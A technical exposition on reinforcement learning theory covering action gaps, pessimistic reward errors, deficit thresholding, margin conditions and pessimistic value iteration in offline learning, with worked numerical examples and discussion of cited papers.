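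The factor of two appears because errors can close a gap from both sides. Write Q̃ for the best attainable action values under r̃. For any action x available in state s at step h, let shift(x) = Q̃_h(s,x) − Q*_h(s,x) be the amount by which the errors raise its value. If a suboptimal action a overtakes the best action a*, the two shifts must differ by at least the gap:

    gap_h(s,a) ≤ shift(a) − shift(a*)

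*Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same step in the proof of a lemma, for problems where the transition probabilities may change as well as the rewards. The errors can raise the value of the worse action by as much as Hε and lower the value of the better one by as much again. With a pessimistic reward, shift(a) is never positive, so only the fall in the better action's value can close the gap.

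In the two-route problem, if errors can go in both directions, the planner is guaranteed to take route a when 6ε < 0.3, or ε < 0.05. With ε = 0.04, route a at worst appears to give a reward of 0.56 a step and route b 0.54, so the planner still takes route a. With ε = 0.06, the estimated rewards can be 0.54 for route a and 0.56 for route b, and the planner then takes route b. If errors are only downward, the planner takes route a for any deficit below 0.10 a step.

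A planner cannot gain this extra tolerance by subtracting ε from every reward, since that uniform cut leaves its policy unchanged.

Errors do the most harm when they are about as large as the gap. Suppose the total deficit can be as much as 0.45. If one action is better than the only alternative by 0.50, the planner cannot choose wrongly. With a gap of 0.44 it could lose 0.44, and with a gap of 0.01 it could lose only 0.01. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) makes the same point about noisy estimates of action values, where the policy is harmed only when the gap is of similar size to the noise and neither is small. It adds that errors can spread between states as a learner updates its estimates, so that an action far worse than the best looks optimal because it leads to states whose values are badly misestimated. The conditions above allow for this by adding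 up the errors over all the remaining steps.

### A small loss does not make a policy optimal

The recovery proof relies on the policy's loss being below gap_min from every state at every step. A loss below gap_min only from the start is a much weaker condition because, as Wang and colleagues point out, such a policy may still choose badly in states it seldom reaches.

The relation between gaps and losses makes this precise. For any policy π,

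    loss = Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a d^π_h(s,a) · gap_h(s,a)

so the loss is the expected total of the gaps that the policy incurs on its path. To prove this, write the expected gap at step h as the expected value of V*_h at the current state, minus the expected reward, minus the expected value of V*_{h+1} at the next state. When we add these up over all steps, the V* terms cancel except for the first, leaving V*_1 minus the expected total reward of π.

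Each mistake adds at least gap_min to the loss, so the expected number of mistakes per episode is at most the loss divided by gap_min. If the loss is below gap_min, the policy averages fewer than one mistake per episode, but it could still make a mistake in one episode out of a hundred.

For example, suppose that with probability 0.01 a closed road on route a forces the decision maker to choose between two detours at step 2. The good detour gives a reward of 0.6 at each of the two remaining steps, and the bad one gives 0.1 at each. The gap between them is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and gap_min for the whole problem is still 0.3. A policy that takes route a, and the bad detour when the road is closed, has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01. The policy is not optimal, even though its loss is far below gap_min.

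A pessimistic planner can end up with this policy if its rewards for the good detour are too low by 0.55 a step and all its other rewards are exact. It estimates a total reward of 0.1 for the good detour and 0.2 for the bad one, so it chooses the bad one. The expected deficit along the optimal path is 1.1 from the closed road but 0.011 from the start, so a check at the start alone would miss the problem.

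A deterministic policy is guaranteed to be optimal from the start if it loses less than p · gap_min, where p is the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic optimal policy reaches any state at any step. If a deterministic policy is not optimal from the start, there is a first step at which it reaches some state with positive probability and makes a mistake there. Before that step it acts exactly as some optimal policy would, so it reaches that state with probability at least p and loses at least p · gap_min. In the detour example p = 0.01, so the loss would have to be below 0.003. If there is a single starting state and the transitions are deterministic, then p = 1 and a loss below gap_min is enough.

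Several papers distinguish the gap of an action from the gap of a policy, but they don't all define the second the same way. Al-Marjani and colleagues use "policy gap" to mean the loss from the starting state. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that an action gap measures the value lost by departing from the best action just once, so it doesn't measure the difference in value between two policies. It defines a policy gap at a state as the smallest difference in value there between a given policy and any policy that acts differently in that state.

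When the horizon is finite and the policy can change from step to step, this smallest difference for an optimal policy equals the smallest action gap at that step and state, because the rival policy can act optimally afterwards. The objection is stronger in problems without a last step, when a policy must always act the same way in the same state. A policy that makes a mistake in one state then repeats it every time it returns to that state, so its loss there can be much larger than the action gap.

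### Creating a gap with random rewards

Some proofs need a gap in problems that may not have one. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study planning in discounted problems with transition probabilities estimated from samples, and their proof needs the best action in each state of the estimated problem to stand clear of the others. They therefore add to each reward an independent random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and ω. With probability at least 1 − δ, the problem with the noisy rewards has a single best action in every state, ahead of the others by at least

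    ι = ω · δ · (1 − γ) / (3 · S · A²)

in the form that Vaswani and colleagues give.

The argument is simplest with a finite horizon. Once backward induction has computed the later values, the value of each action at a given step and state is a fixed number plus that action's own noise. Two actions can be within g of each other only if the noise on one falls in an interval of length 2g, whose position depends on the other, and this has probability at most 2g/ω. There are H·S combinations of step and state, each with A(A − 1)/2 pairs of actions, so the probability of a near tie anywhere is at most H·S·A²·g/ω. Setting g = ωδ/(H·S·A²) makes this bound equal to δ. In a discounted problem, the decision maker can return to the same state, so the noise on an action also changes the value of what follows it, and the proof is harder.

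These gaps are very small. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, ω = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees a gap of about 0.0000004. The noise can change a policy's value by up to ω/(1 − γ) = 0.1.

Even a gap this small is enough for the proof, which uses it to limit the policies the planner could choose. The planner's policy depends on the samples used to estimate the transition probabilities, so the usual error bounds for a policy fixed in advance don't apply. For each state and action, Li and colleagues construct a substitute problem in which the action leads back to the same state and gives a reward u, chosen to keep the optimal values the same. The samples for that state and action affect the substitute problem only through u. Because of the gap, rounding u to a fine enough grid doesn't change the optimal policy. The policy must therefore be one of a limited list that doesn't depend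 on those samples. A smaller gap requires a finer grid and a longer list, but the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Vaswani and colleagues apply the method to constrained problems, in which a policy must maximise one reward while keeping the total of a second above a threshold. Their algorithm repeatedly solves unconstrained problems whose reward is the first plus a multiple of the second. They need a gap for every multiple the algorithm might use, so the gap they can guarantee is inversely proportional to the number of multiples.

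The noise also helps with computation. Iterative planning methods normally only approximate action values, but once every error is below half the gap, the action with the highest computed value is the best one. Li and colleagues show that two standard methods find the exact optimal policy of the noisy problem in a modest number of iterations.

Adding noise to the rewards does not create a gap in the original problem, because the true rewards stay the same. If actions x and y again have true totals of 1 and 0.99, and noise of up to 0.05 is added to each of the four rewards, y has the higher noisy total in about 37% of draws. The planner then picks y, the unique best action in the noisy problem, and loses 0.01 in the original.

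A bound on the loss carries over to the original problem. The added amounts lie between 0 and ω, so by the spread bound the policy loses at most Hω, or ω/(1 − γ) with discounting. The theorem of Li and colleagues accordingly guarantees a policy that loses at most ε, and they choose ω much smaller than ε. If Hω is less than the original gap_min, the same argument as before shows that the policy is fully optimal for the original problem. Choosing ω this way requires knowing gap_min or a lower bound on it.

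The noise also does not protect a planner whose rewards are wrong. If the reward for x is too low by 0.02, y appears better by 0.01. Noise with ω below 0.005 is too small to reverse a gap of 0.01, so it cannot correct the planner's mistake, just as it cannot reverse the true order of x and y.

Li and colleagues also give a method that has the same guarantee on the loss but does not change the rewards. The planner numbers the actions, draws a random tolerance between 0 and ω, and in each state takes the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within that tolerance of the best.

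*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) instead changes the update rule that computes the action values, to widen the gaps between them while preserving an optimal policy. In its experiments, this significantly improved policies that choose the action with the highest approximate value, because approximation errors then had to be larger to change which action was chosen.

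## When the gap is too small in some places

The recovery condition requires the total deficit along the optimal path to stay below gap_min from every step and state. One badly measured state is enough to violate it, even if the decision maker almost never visits that state. In a large problem, gap_min may also be so close to zero that no realistic reward function meets the condition. The loss can still be small in both cases, because mistakes in rare states, or between nearly equal actions, add little to it on average.

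### Ignoring small deficits

Wang and colleagues deal with rare, badly measured states by a technique they call deficit thresholding. At every step, state and action, they ignore the deficit up to gap_min/(2H) and keep only the remainder:

    x_h(s,a) = max{ 0, e_h(s,a) − gap_min/(2H) }

Write X(π) for the expected total remainder along the path of π. Then

    loss ≤ 2 · X(π*)

The plain bound, D(π*), counts every deficit in full. The thresholded bound counts only the part above the threshold, but counts it twice.

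To prove it, we choose π* so that it takes the same action as π⁻ wherever π⁻ takes an optimal one. The two policies then disagree only where π⁻ takes a suboptimal action. Let k and s be the step and state at which they first disagree. Before step k they take the same actions, so they collect the same rewards and reach s with the same probability. All of the loss therefore arises from the first disagreement onwards, and the loss from there is L = V*_k(s) − V^π⁻_k(s).

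Since π⁻ takes a suboptimal action in s, L is at least gap_min. The plain bound, applied from step k and state s, gives L ≤ D_k(s). Thresholding removes at most gap_min/(2H) at each of at most H steps, so it removes at most gap_min/2 from D_k(s). With X_k(s) for the expected remainder from that point on,

    L ≤ D_k(s) ≤ X_k(s) + gap_min/2 ≤ X_k(s) + L/2

and hence L ≤ 2·X_k(s). Now average over all the places where the first disagreement can happen. The left side becomes the loss of π⁻. The right side is at most 2·X(π*), because π* reaches those places with the same probabilities and no remainder is negative.

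The main text of the paper states this result with an extra step, which places V* − V⁻(π*) between the loss and the bound. This step is false because V* − V⁻(π*) is the total deficit D(π*), which can exceed the bound. When every deficit is positive but below the threshold, D(π*) is positive and the bound is zero. The theorem in the paper's appendix omits this step, and its proof, which also follows the two policies to their first disagreement, is sound.

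The appendix also states the bound for some optimal policy rather than for every one, which matters when optimal actions tie. Suppose that in a two-step problem, the first action is x or y, and either can earn 0.5 at each step. After y, there is a one in ten chance of reaching a state with a choice between rewards of 0.5 and 0.1. Then gap_min is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.1. Let the deficit be 0.1 at both steps on x's path, 0.45 on the better action in the rare state, and zero elsewhere. The planner values x at 0.80 and y at 0.96, so it takes y, chooses wrongly in the rare state and loses 0.04 on average. The optimal policy that takes x has zero remainder, so its remainder cannot bound this loss. The optimal policy that takes y has an expected remainder of 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.035, which gives a correct bound of 0.07.

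### Where thresholding helps

In the two-route problem, gap_min is 0.3 and H is 3, so the threshold is 0.05. Suppose the rewards on route b are exact and those on route a are too low by the same amount at every step.

| Deficit per step on route a | Plain bound | Thresholded bound | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 0.101 | 0.303 | 0.306 | 0.300 |
| 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.300 |

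Thresholding improves on the plain bound only in the top two rows, where the recovery condition already guarantees zero loss. The same is true whenever the deficit is a constant e along the optimal path. The plain bound is then He and the thresholded bound is max(0, 2He − gap_min), so the thresholded bound is smaller only if He < gap_min. The row for 0.101 also shows that the factor of two cannot be reduced with this threshold.

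Thresholding is more useful when the deficits are uneven. Suppose the two-route problem has many possible starting states, with the same true rewards from each. From one start in 100, the rewards on route a are too low by 0.5 a step. From the others they are too low by 0.04, and on route b they are too low by 0.02 throughout. The plain bound is

    0.01 × 3 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 3 × 0.04 = 0.134

and most of it comes from the well-measured starts. Thresholding removes their deficits completely, because 0.04 is below 0.05, and leaves

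    2 × 0.01 × 3 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.027

The true loss is 0.003. From the rare start, the planner is given rewards of 0.10 per step on route a and 0.48 on route b, so it takes b and loses 0.3. From every other start, the rewards are 0.56 and 0.48, so it correctly takes a.

Two other arguments give smaller bounds here than thresholding does. The sharper bound, D(π*) − D(π⁻), is 0.014, but it requires a lower limit on the deficits along the path of π⁻, which a planner who has only upper limits can't supply. Treating the starts separately gives a loss of zero from the 99 good ones, by the recovery condition, and at most 1.5 from the bad one, by the plain bound, for an average of at most 0.015 over all 100 starts. The thresholded bound is larger, but it doesn't require sorting the states into good and bad. It is a sum over steps, states and actions in which each deficit is weighted by its own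 visit probability, so an analyst who can limit each deficit separately, for instance from the number of observations behind it, can use those limits directly in the sum.

The badly measured state can also lie in the middle of a route. In the closed-road example, there is a 0.01 probability that the decision maker on route a has to choose a detour, and the rewards on the good detour are too low by 0.55 a step. If the other rewards along route a are too low by 0.04, the loss is 0.010, the plain bound is 0.130 and the thresholded bound is 0.020. If the other rewards are exact, the plain bound falls to 0.011 and the thresholded bound stays at 0.020. Here thresholding makes the bound worse because there are no small deficits to ignore.

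### Other thresholds

The proof works for any fraction θ of the gap, from 0 up to but not including 1. Ignoring deficits up to θ·gap_min/H changes its last step to L ≤ X_k(s) + θL, so

    loss ≤ X(π*) / (1 − θ)

With θ = 0 this is the plain bound. As θ approaches 1, the range of deficits that give a bound of zero extends toward gap_min/H, the per-step limit for exact recovery. In the example with the rare start, θ = 0.4 puts the threshold at 0.04, just enough to remove the well-measured starts, and the bound falls from 0.027 to 0.0138/0.6 = 0.023. Computing π⁻ requires neither gap_min nor θ, since both appear only in the analysis.

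The threshold can also differ between states and actions, because the proof only requires the ignored amounts to add up to at most gap_min/2, in expectation, along π* from every step and state. Wang and colleagues use this freedom when the deficits come from uncertain transition probabilities. When the next state's value varies a lot, the estimate of its average is noisier and the deficit tends to be larger, so they add to the threshold a term proportional to the estimated variance of that value, divided by H². A single variance can be of order H², but with enough data the expected sum of the variances over an episode is also only of order H², so the ignored amounts stay within the limit.

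Wang and colleagues compare the technique with clipping, which analyses of exploring learners use to discard small overestimates. In those analyses, clipping also uses the gaps of individual bad actions. Wang and colleagues could do the same, but it would not improve their result, because a learner with a fixed dataset doesn't have to try every action.

### A bound in squared deficits

For any threshold τ > 0, the inequality (e − 2τ)² ≥ 0 rearranges to e − τ ≤ e²/(4τ). Setting τ = gap_min/(2H) in the thresholded bound gives

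    loss ≤ (H / gap_min) · Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a d^π*_h(s,a) · e_h(s,a)²

Halving every deficit halves the plain bound but divides this bound by four. Wang and colleagues use the same step, with a constant four times as large, to find how quickly the loss falls as data accumulate. For a fixed set of deficits, this bound may be loose. In the example with the rare start, it is 0.123, only slightly below the plain bound of 0.134.

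### The margin condition

Because gap_min is in the denominator, the squared bound grows without limit as gap_min approaches zero. The thresholded bound stays finite but becomes twice the plain bound, so it is no longer useful. A single near tie between actions anywhere in the problem can cause this.

With continuous states, tiny gaps are normal. If action a is better on one side of a boundary and action b on the other, and their values change continuously, the gap shrinks to zero at the boundary. Short time steps also make gaps small, because a wrong action that the decision maker corrects a moment later reduces the total reward very little. In the simulated bicycle task from *Increasing the Action Gap*, each step lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so each step contributes little to the outcome.

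The useful question is then how often small gaps occur. For a randomly visited state, let the gap be the difference in value between the best action and the best of the suboptimal ones. The margin condition is

    P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c · t^ζ     for every t > 0

for some constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0. The larger ζ is, the rarer small gaps are. As with gap_min, exact ties don't count.

Suppose, for example, that the state is a position on a line and the decision maker is equally likely to be anywhere on it. If the values of two actions cross at an angle, the states with a gap of at most t form an interval whose width is proportional to t, so ζ = 1. If the values only touch, and the gap grows with the square of the distance from that point, the width is proportional to √t and ζ = 1/2. A problem with a positive gap_min satisfies the condition for every ζ, with c = 1/gap_min^ζ. The condition is trivial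 when ζ = 0 and c = 1, because every problem satisfies it.

Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), adapted the condition from statistical classification, where a similar assumption is that few cases lie close to the boundary between two classes. The condition explains why a policy can be nearly optimal even when the estimated action values used to choose it are far from correct.

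The argument for a single decision is short. Suppose that every estimated action value is within ε of the true one and that the planner takes the action with the highest estimate. As before, errors of this size can reverse the order of two actions only if the gap between them is at most 2ε, so a mistake costs no more than 2ε. The expected loss from the decision is therefore at most

    2ε · P(0 < gap ≤ 2ε) ≤ c · (2ε)^(1+ζ)

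With c = ζ = 1 and ε = 0.05, a mistake causes a loss of at most 0.1 and happens at most 10% of the time, so the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst possible expected loss is 0.005, because mistakes still happen up to 10% of the time but the average loss from each is 0.05.

### Whose visits count

Over several steps, the loss is the sum of the gaps along the chosen policy's path, so the natural version of the margin condition concerns the states that this policy visits. Those states are unknown before planning.

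Farahmand instead imposes the condition on the states that an optimal policy visits in the long run. The theorem covers discounted problems with two actions and gives

    loss ≤ C · c · (2ε)^(1+ζ)

The additional factor C, the concentrability coefficient, measures how much more often other policies can visit a state than the optimal policy does. For a given policy, r_m is the largest ratio, over all states, of the probability of being in a state after m steps to the optimal policy's long-run probability of being there. C is the largest value, over all policies, of the sum of γ^m r_m over m. The proof starts from the discounted sum of gaps along the chosen policy's path and uses these ratios to bound each term by a multiple of the average gap over the optimal policy's visits.

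C is never below 1/(1 − γ), because the largest ratio between two probability distributions is at least 1. With γ = 0.95, C is at least 20, so the earlier figures give a bound of 0.2 at best, compared with 2 without the margin condition. If some policy can reach a state that the optimal policy never visits in the long run, C is infinite and the theorem does not bound the loss.

*Increasing the Action Gap* gives an example of a discounted problem in which repeating a mistake increases the loss. Eating cake gives a reward of 1 but, with probability 1/2, moves the decision maker to a permanently bad state. Abstaining gives no reward but is better by a small amount ε. An error of ε in the estimates is enough to make eating look as good as abstaining. A decision maker who then eats every time loses ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε when γ = 0.9, while one who eats only once loses ε. The paper's update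 rule widens the gap to this larger amount by valuing an action as if the decision maker will repeat it for as long as the state stays the same.

Farahmand illustrates the theorem with a random walk along a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. Over k rounds of value iteration (repeated backward induction updates), the largest error in the action values falls in proportion to γ^k, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). After 50 rounds, the error has fallen by a factor of about 13 and the loss by about 115.

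The improvement depends on how one measures the error. The power 1 + ζ applies when the estimates are within ε everywhere. If only the p-th power mean of the error over the optimal policy's visits is small, the power in the theorem is p(1 + ζ)/(p + ζ). With ζ = 1, this is 4/3 for the root mean square error (p = 2). For the mean absolute error (p = 1), it is 1 for every ζ, so the margin condition does not improve the rate.

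A second theorem covers value iteration with a new error in each round. Its bound grows with a weighted average of the mean squared errors, raised to the power (1 + ζ)/(2 + ζ), and the most recent rounds get the most weight. An earlier analysis without the margin condition had the power 1/2. Farahmand left the extension to more than two actions for later work.

### The margin condition with pessimistic rewards

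With a finite horizon and pessimistic rewards, the first-disagreement argument gives a bound that uses the visits of π* and needs no concentrability coefficient. It also allows any number of actions. Suppose that D_h(s) ≤ δ at every step and state, and again choose π* to agree with π⁻ wherever π⁻ takes an optimal action. At the first disagreement, the loss still to come is at most δ. It is also at least as large as the gap of the action that π⁻ takes, so that gap is at most δ. Hence

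    loss ≤ δ · P(π* meets a state with 0 < gap ≤ δ)
         ≤ δ · H · c · δ^ζ  =  H · c · δ^(1+ζ)

if the margin condition holds for the states that π* visits at each step. The upper line never exceeds δ, so it is at least as good as the plain bound with the same δ. The lower line improves on δ only when H·c·δ^ζ is below 1. With c = ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, that means fewer than 20 steps at which a decision could go wrong.

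In the two-route problem, suppose that route a's total advantage is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across starting states. The infimum of the gaps is zero, so thresholding is useless. Suppose also that route a's rewards are too low by 0.05 in total and route b's are exact. The plain bound is 0.05. Because there is only one decision, the factor H drops out and the margin bound is 0.05² = 0.0025. The planner chooses the wrong route from 5% of the starting states and loses 0.025 on average from each of those, so the true expected loss is 0.00125. Halving the deficit to 0.025 cuts this loss to a quarter, about 0.0003.

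The limit δ usually also grows with the horizon. If we know only that no deficit exceeds e_max, then δ is H·e_max and the bound becomes c · H^(2+ζ) · e_max^(1+ζ). In long problems, the higher power of the error therefore comes with a higher power of H.

### Theorem-proving agents

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) applies a margin condition to AI systems that search for formal proofs. A language model proposes proof steps, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies them and returns what remains to be proved. The paper models the search as a finite-horizon MDP in which the horizon B is the number of calls to the checker allowed. The value of a state is the probability of completing the proof within the remaining calls. The prover learns to estimate this probability for each possible step and takes the step with the highest estimate.

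If every estimate is within ε of the optimal value, the prover's success rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most 2ε times the average number of calls it makes before it finishes or runs out of calls. With ε = 0.01 and an average of 20 calls, the shortfall is at most 0.4. Under a margin condition with exponent β and constant c, the factor 2ε becomes 2c·(2ε)^(1+β), although the proof supports the bound without the leading 2.

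The condition must hold for the states the learned prover visits while the proof is unfinished. This avoids a concentrability coefficient, but no one can check the condition until the prover exists. Sonoda and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that one early mistake can lead the prover into a dead end or a region where the shortest remaining proof is much longer.

The paper's condition also counts ties, because it limits the probability of all gaps up to t, including zero. This is a severe restriction in this model because the checker is deterministic. From any state, an optimal prover either can finish in time or cannot, and the paper proves that the optimal values are all 0 or 1. The gap between the two best steps is then also 0 or 1. With β > 0, the condition holds only if each unfinished state the prover visits has exactly one candidate step that can still lead to a proof in time.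 Any prover whose estimates are all off by less than 1/2 would always find that step and lose nothing.

Leaving out ties, as Farahmand does, would make the condition far less restrictive, but the exponent would still not improve the bound. The smallest positive gap would be 1, so errors below 1/2 could never make the prover choose a hopeless step when a successful one was available. The faster rate would matter in a model whose optimal values lie between 0 and 1, such as one with random transitions. The basic bound of 2ε per call doesn't depend on the margin condition.

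### Deep V-learning

Deep V-learning trains a neural network to estimate the value of each state, and chooses actions by combining this network with a model that predicts the result of each action. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses this method for fixed-horizon problems. Training proceeds in blocks. Within each block, a frozen copy of the network supplies the training targets, while the current network keeps changing and selects the actions.

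The selected action can differ from the one the frozen copy ranks best, either because the current network has drifted from the frozen copy or because the predictive model is wrong. If the drift is at most d and the error in the predicted scores is at most η, the score of any action shifts by at most Λ = γd + η. The choice can then change only where the frozen network's gap is at most 2Λ. Kolomeytsev therefore imposes the margin condition on the frozen network's gaps, with states drawn from the replay distribution, which is the distribution of stored experience used for training.

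With margin exponent α and constant c, the error that wrong actions add to one training update is at most

    c^(1/p) · (2Λ)^(1 + α/p)

where p depends on how well the replay distribution covers the states that policies can reach. If the ratios between the probabilities of reaching a state and of finding it in the replay data have a common limit, p is 1. If only their mean square has a limit, p is 2. With c = α = 1 and Λ = 0.05, the bound is 0.010 for p = 1 and 0.032 for p = 2, compared with 0.1 without the margin condition.

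The power of Λ in the bound cannot be improved for a single update. Kolomeytsev constructs a problem in which the advantage of one action grows steadily from zero across a range of states, and the drift lowers that action's score while raising the other's. Wrong choices then occur exactly where the gap is below 2Λ. For c = α = p = 1 and Λ = 0.05, the error is 0.005, half the bound. This example doesn't show whether the bound on the final policy's loss is equally tight, because errors from different updates may not all reach their worst case together.

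Ties need more care here than in Farahmand's theorem, since the frozen network changes from block to block. Two actions that are exactly equal under the true values will usually have slightly different values under the frozen network, so a harmless tie becomes a small positive gap. Kolomeytsev gives a way to start from a condition on the true gaps instead. Suppose that the true gaps satisfy the margin condition, that a fraction κ of the replayed states have exact ties, and that the frozen network's action values are within b of the optimal ones. The probability that the frozen network's gap is at most t is then at most

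    κ + c · (t + 2b)^α

With c = α = p = 1 and Λ = b = 0.05, the error from wrong actions is at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if there are no ties, and at most 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 if a fifth of the states have ties. As the errors shrink, the ties' contribution falls only in proportion to Λ, so the faster rate requires κ to be zero. It also requires b to shrink with Λ.

The policy used after training still relies on approximate scores, and a further result bounds the loss this adds. A score error of η can add as much as 2η to the loss at each step, before discounting. Under a margin condition, the added loss is also at most c^(1/p)·(2η)^(1+α/p) times a coverage factor for that step, and the analysis can use the smaller bound. For c = α = p = 1 and η = 0.05, the first bound is 0.1 and the second is 0.01 times the coverage factor, so the margin condition helps only at steps where that factor is below 10.

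More training does not necessarily remove the effect of errors in the predicted rewards. Kolomeytsev constructs a three-step problem with two actions in which the predicted rewards are wrong by η and there is no other error. However long training continues, the loss never falls below a level that can be arbitrarily close to 2γη, which is 0.09 when γ = 0.9 and η = 0.05.

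## Offline reinforcement learning: uncertainty penalties as lowered rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner creates its own pessimistic rewards, whereas the planner in the problems so far was given them. The learner has a fixed record of past episodes and lowers its estimates where the record has little data. It usually has to estimate the transition probabilities too, but the bounds for lowered rewards still apply because an error in the transitions can be rewritten as an error in the rewards.

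### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *Lecture 3*, Jamieson gives several reasons for learning without experiments. Trying out drug doses in intensive care could harm patients, robot time is expensive, and a trader cannot undo a bad trade. Hospitals, car makers and websites also hold years of records.

The dataset consists of K episodes, each listing the state, action and reward at every step. Jin and colleagues require only that, given the state and action, the reward and next state come from the true problem. The data collector may have chosen actions in any way, even changing the method from one episode to the next, so the data may not include the actions an optimal policy would take.

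### How luck misleads the learner

The bandit in the first section showed that one lucky observation can make a bad action look best. Jin and colleagues study the same kind of bandit with many actions, which makes such luck much more likely. Suppose that one good action has mean reward 1 and appears 10,000 times in the data, and that 100 bad actions have mean 0 and appear once each. The good action's average is very close to 1, but the highest of the 100 single observations is about 2.5 on average. A learner who takes the action with the highest average therefore almost certainly takes a bad one and loses 1.

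Write μ(a) for the true mean of action a, μ̂(a) for its average in the data, and â for the action the learner takes. The three-part split of the loss by Jin and colleagues becomes

    loss = [μ̂(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)] + [μ̂(a*) − μ̂(â)]
         ≈       2.5      +        0        −       1.5        =  1

The first bracket is the spurious correlation, the second is the intrinsic uncertainty, and the third is the optimisation error. The first bracket would average zero for an action chosen before anyone looked at the data. It is large here because the same data produce both the errors and the choice of action.

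The bandit penalty from the first section corrects this. With δ = 0.1, it subtracts 4.1 from the estimate for each bad action and 0.04 from the estimate for the good action. The bad action with the highest estimate then scores about −1.6, and the good action scores 0.96.

The same thing happens when rewards are bounded. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) consider a best action whose reward is always 1/2 and other actions whose reward is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If ten of the other actions appear once each in the data, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them has an observed reward of 1 and looks best. They also prove that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up about 91% of the data on average, but choosing the action with the highest average observed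 reward still has an expected loss of nearly 0.3.

Over several steps, a planner effectively compares a huge number of policies, many of which pass through states that the data hardly cover. If the few recorded transitions from such a state led to good outcomes by chance, the planner may take a detour to reach that state. Jamieson calls this the exploitation trap.

### Pessimistic value iteration

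The remedy of Jin and colleagues is backward induction with a subtraction at every step. The learner sets V⁻ to zero after the last step and works from h = H down to h = 1. At each step it does the following:

1. For every state and action, estimate the reward plus the expected value V⁻_{h+1} of the next state. In a small problem, this is the average of r + V⁻_{h+1}(s′) over the recorded visits to that state and action at step h.
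2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s,a), which is larger where the data are thinner.
3. Truncate the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the range of possible totals. This gives Q⁻_h(s,a).
4. In each state, take the action with the highest Q⁻_h(s,a) and let V⁻_h(s) be that highest value.
5. Move back to step h − 1.

Penalties at later steps lower the scores of actions at earlier steps. An action with plenty of data still gets a low score if it leads to states where every action has little data, because V⁻_{h+1} is already low there.

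To state the condition on Γ, write B̂_h(s,a) for the estimate in the first step and B_h(s,a) for the quantity it estimates:

    B_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) · V⁻_{h+1}(s′)

Jin and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

    |B̂_h(s,a) − B_h(s,a)| ≤ Γ_h(s,a)    at every step, state and action at once

Whenever this event occurs, their theorem guarantees that the learned policy satisfies

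    loss ≤ 2 · Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a d^π*_h(s,a) · Γ_h(s,a)

from every starting state. The right-hand side is twice the expected total penalty along the path of the optimal policy. Penalties elsewhere do not appear in it.

The condition doesn't require an accurate estimate of every transition probability. It only requires an accurate average of one function, V⁻_{h+1}, over the next state. When the rewards are known, Jamieson uses the penalty

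    Γ_h(s,a) = H · √( log(8SAH/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of recorded visits and δ the permitted failure probability. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded observations can stray from its mean. With 10 states, 2 actions, 3 steps and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.62 after 100 visits and 0.06 after 10,000.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a function fixed independently of the observations, but the learner computes V⁻_{h+1} from the dataset. Jamieson avoids the problem by assuming separate, independent samples for each step, so that V⁻_{h+1} depends only on the later steps' samples. In recorded episodes, the samples at different steps are linked, so Jin and colleagues either enlarge the penalty to cover every value function the procedure might produce, or divide the episodes into H groups and use a different group at each step. Wang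 and colleagues get the needed independence by subsampling, without splitting the data into H groups.

### The imagined reward

The value-function sandwich compares problems that differ only in their rewards. The learner's estimated problem differs from the true one in its transitions too. Wang and colleagues get round this by constructing an imagined problem that has the true transition probabilities and the reward

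    r⁻_h(s,a) = Q⁻_h(s,a) − Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) · V⁻_{h+1}(s′)

Moving the sum to the other side gives

    Q⁻_h(s,a) = r⁻_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) · V⁻_{h+1}(s′)
    V⁻_h(s)   = max_a Q⁻_h(s,a)

These are the two lines of backward induction, so Q⁻ is exactly the optimal action value of the imagined problem, and the learned policy π⁻ is optimal in it. This would be true for any numbers Q⁻. The penalty is needed only to ensure that r⁻ never exceeds r.

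The deficit is e_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) − r⁻_h(s,a) = B_h(s,a) − Q⁻_h(s,a), the same quantity as the error term of Jin and colleagues. Under the condition on Γ, the estimate B̂ lies between B − Γ and B + Γ, so after the subtraction the score lies between B − 2Γ and B. Truncation preserves both limits. B itself lies between 0 and H − h + 1, so a score that is at most B never exceeds the upper cut-off, and raising a negative score to zero cannot lift it above B. Hence

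    0 ≤ e_h(s,a) ≤ 2Γ_h(s,a)

One Γ is the amount the learner subtracts. The other allows for an estimate that was already too low.

So r⁻ is a pessimistic reward, and the plain bound, loss ≤ D(π*), directly gives the theorem of Jin and colleagues. The earlier results also apply. For example, if twice the expected penalty along π* is below gap_min starting from every step and state, then π⁻ takes only optimal actions.

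The reward r⁻ is used only in the proof, because the learner would need the true transition probabilities to compute it. But the learner knows V⁻_1, which is the value of π⁻ in the imagined problem and therefore a lower bound on the true value of π⁻. Jamieson proves this bound directly, by induction from the last step.

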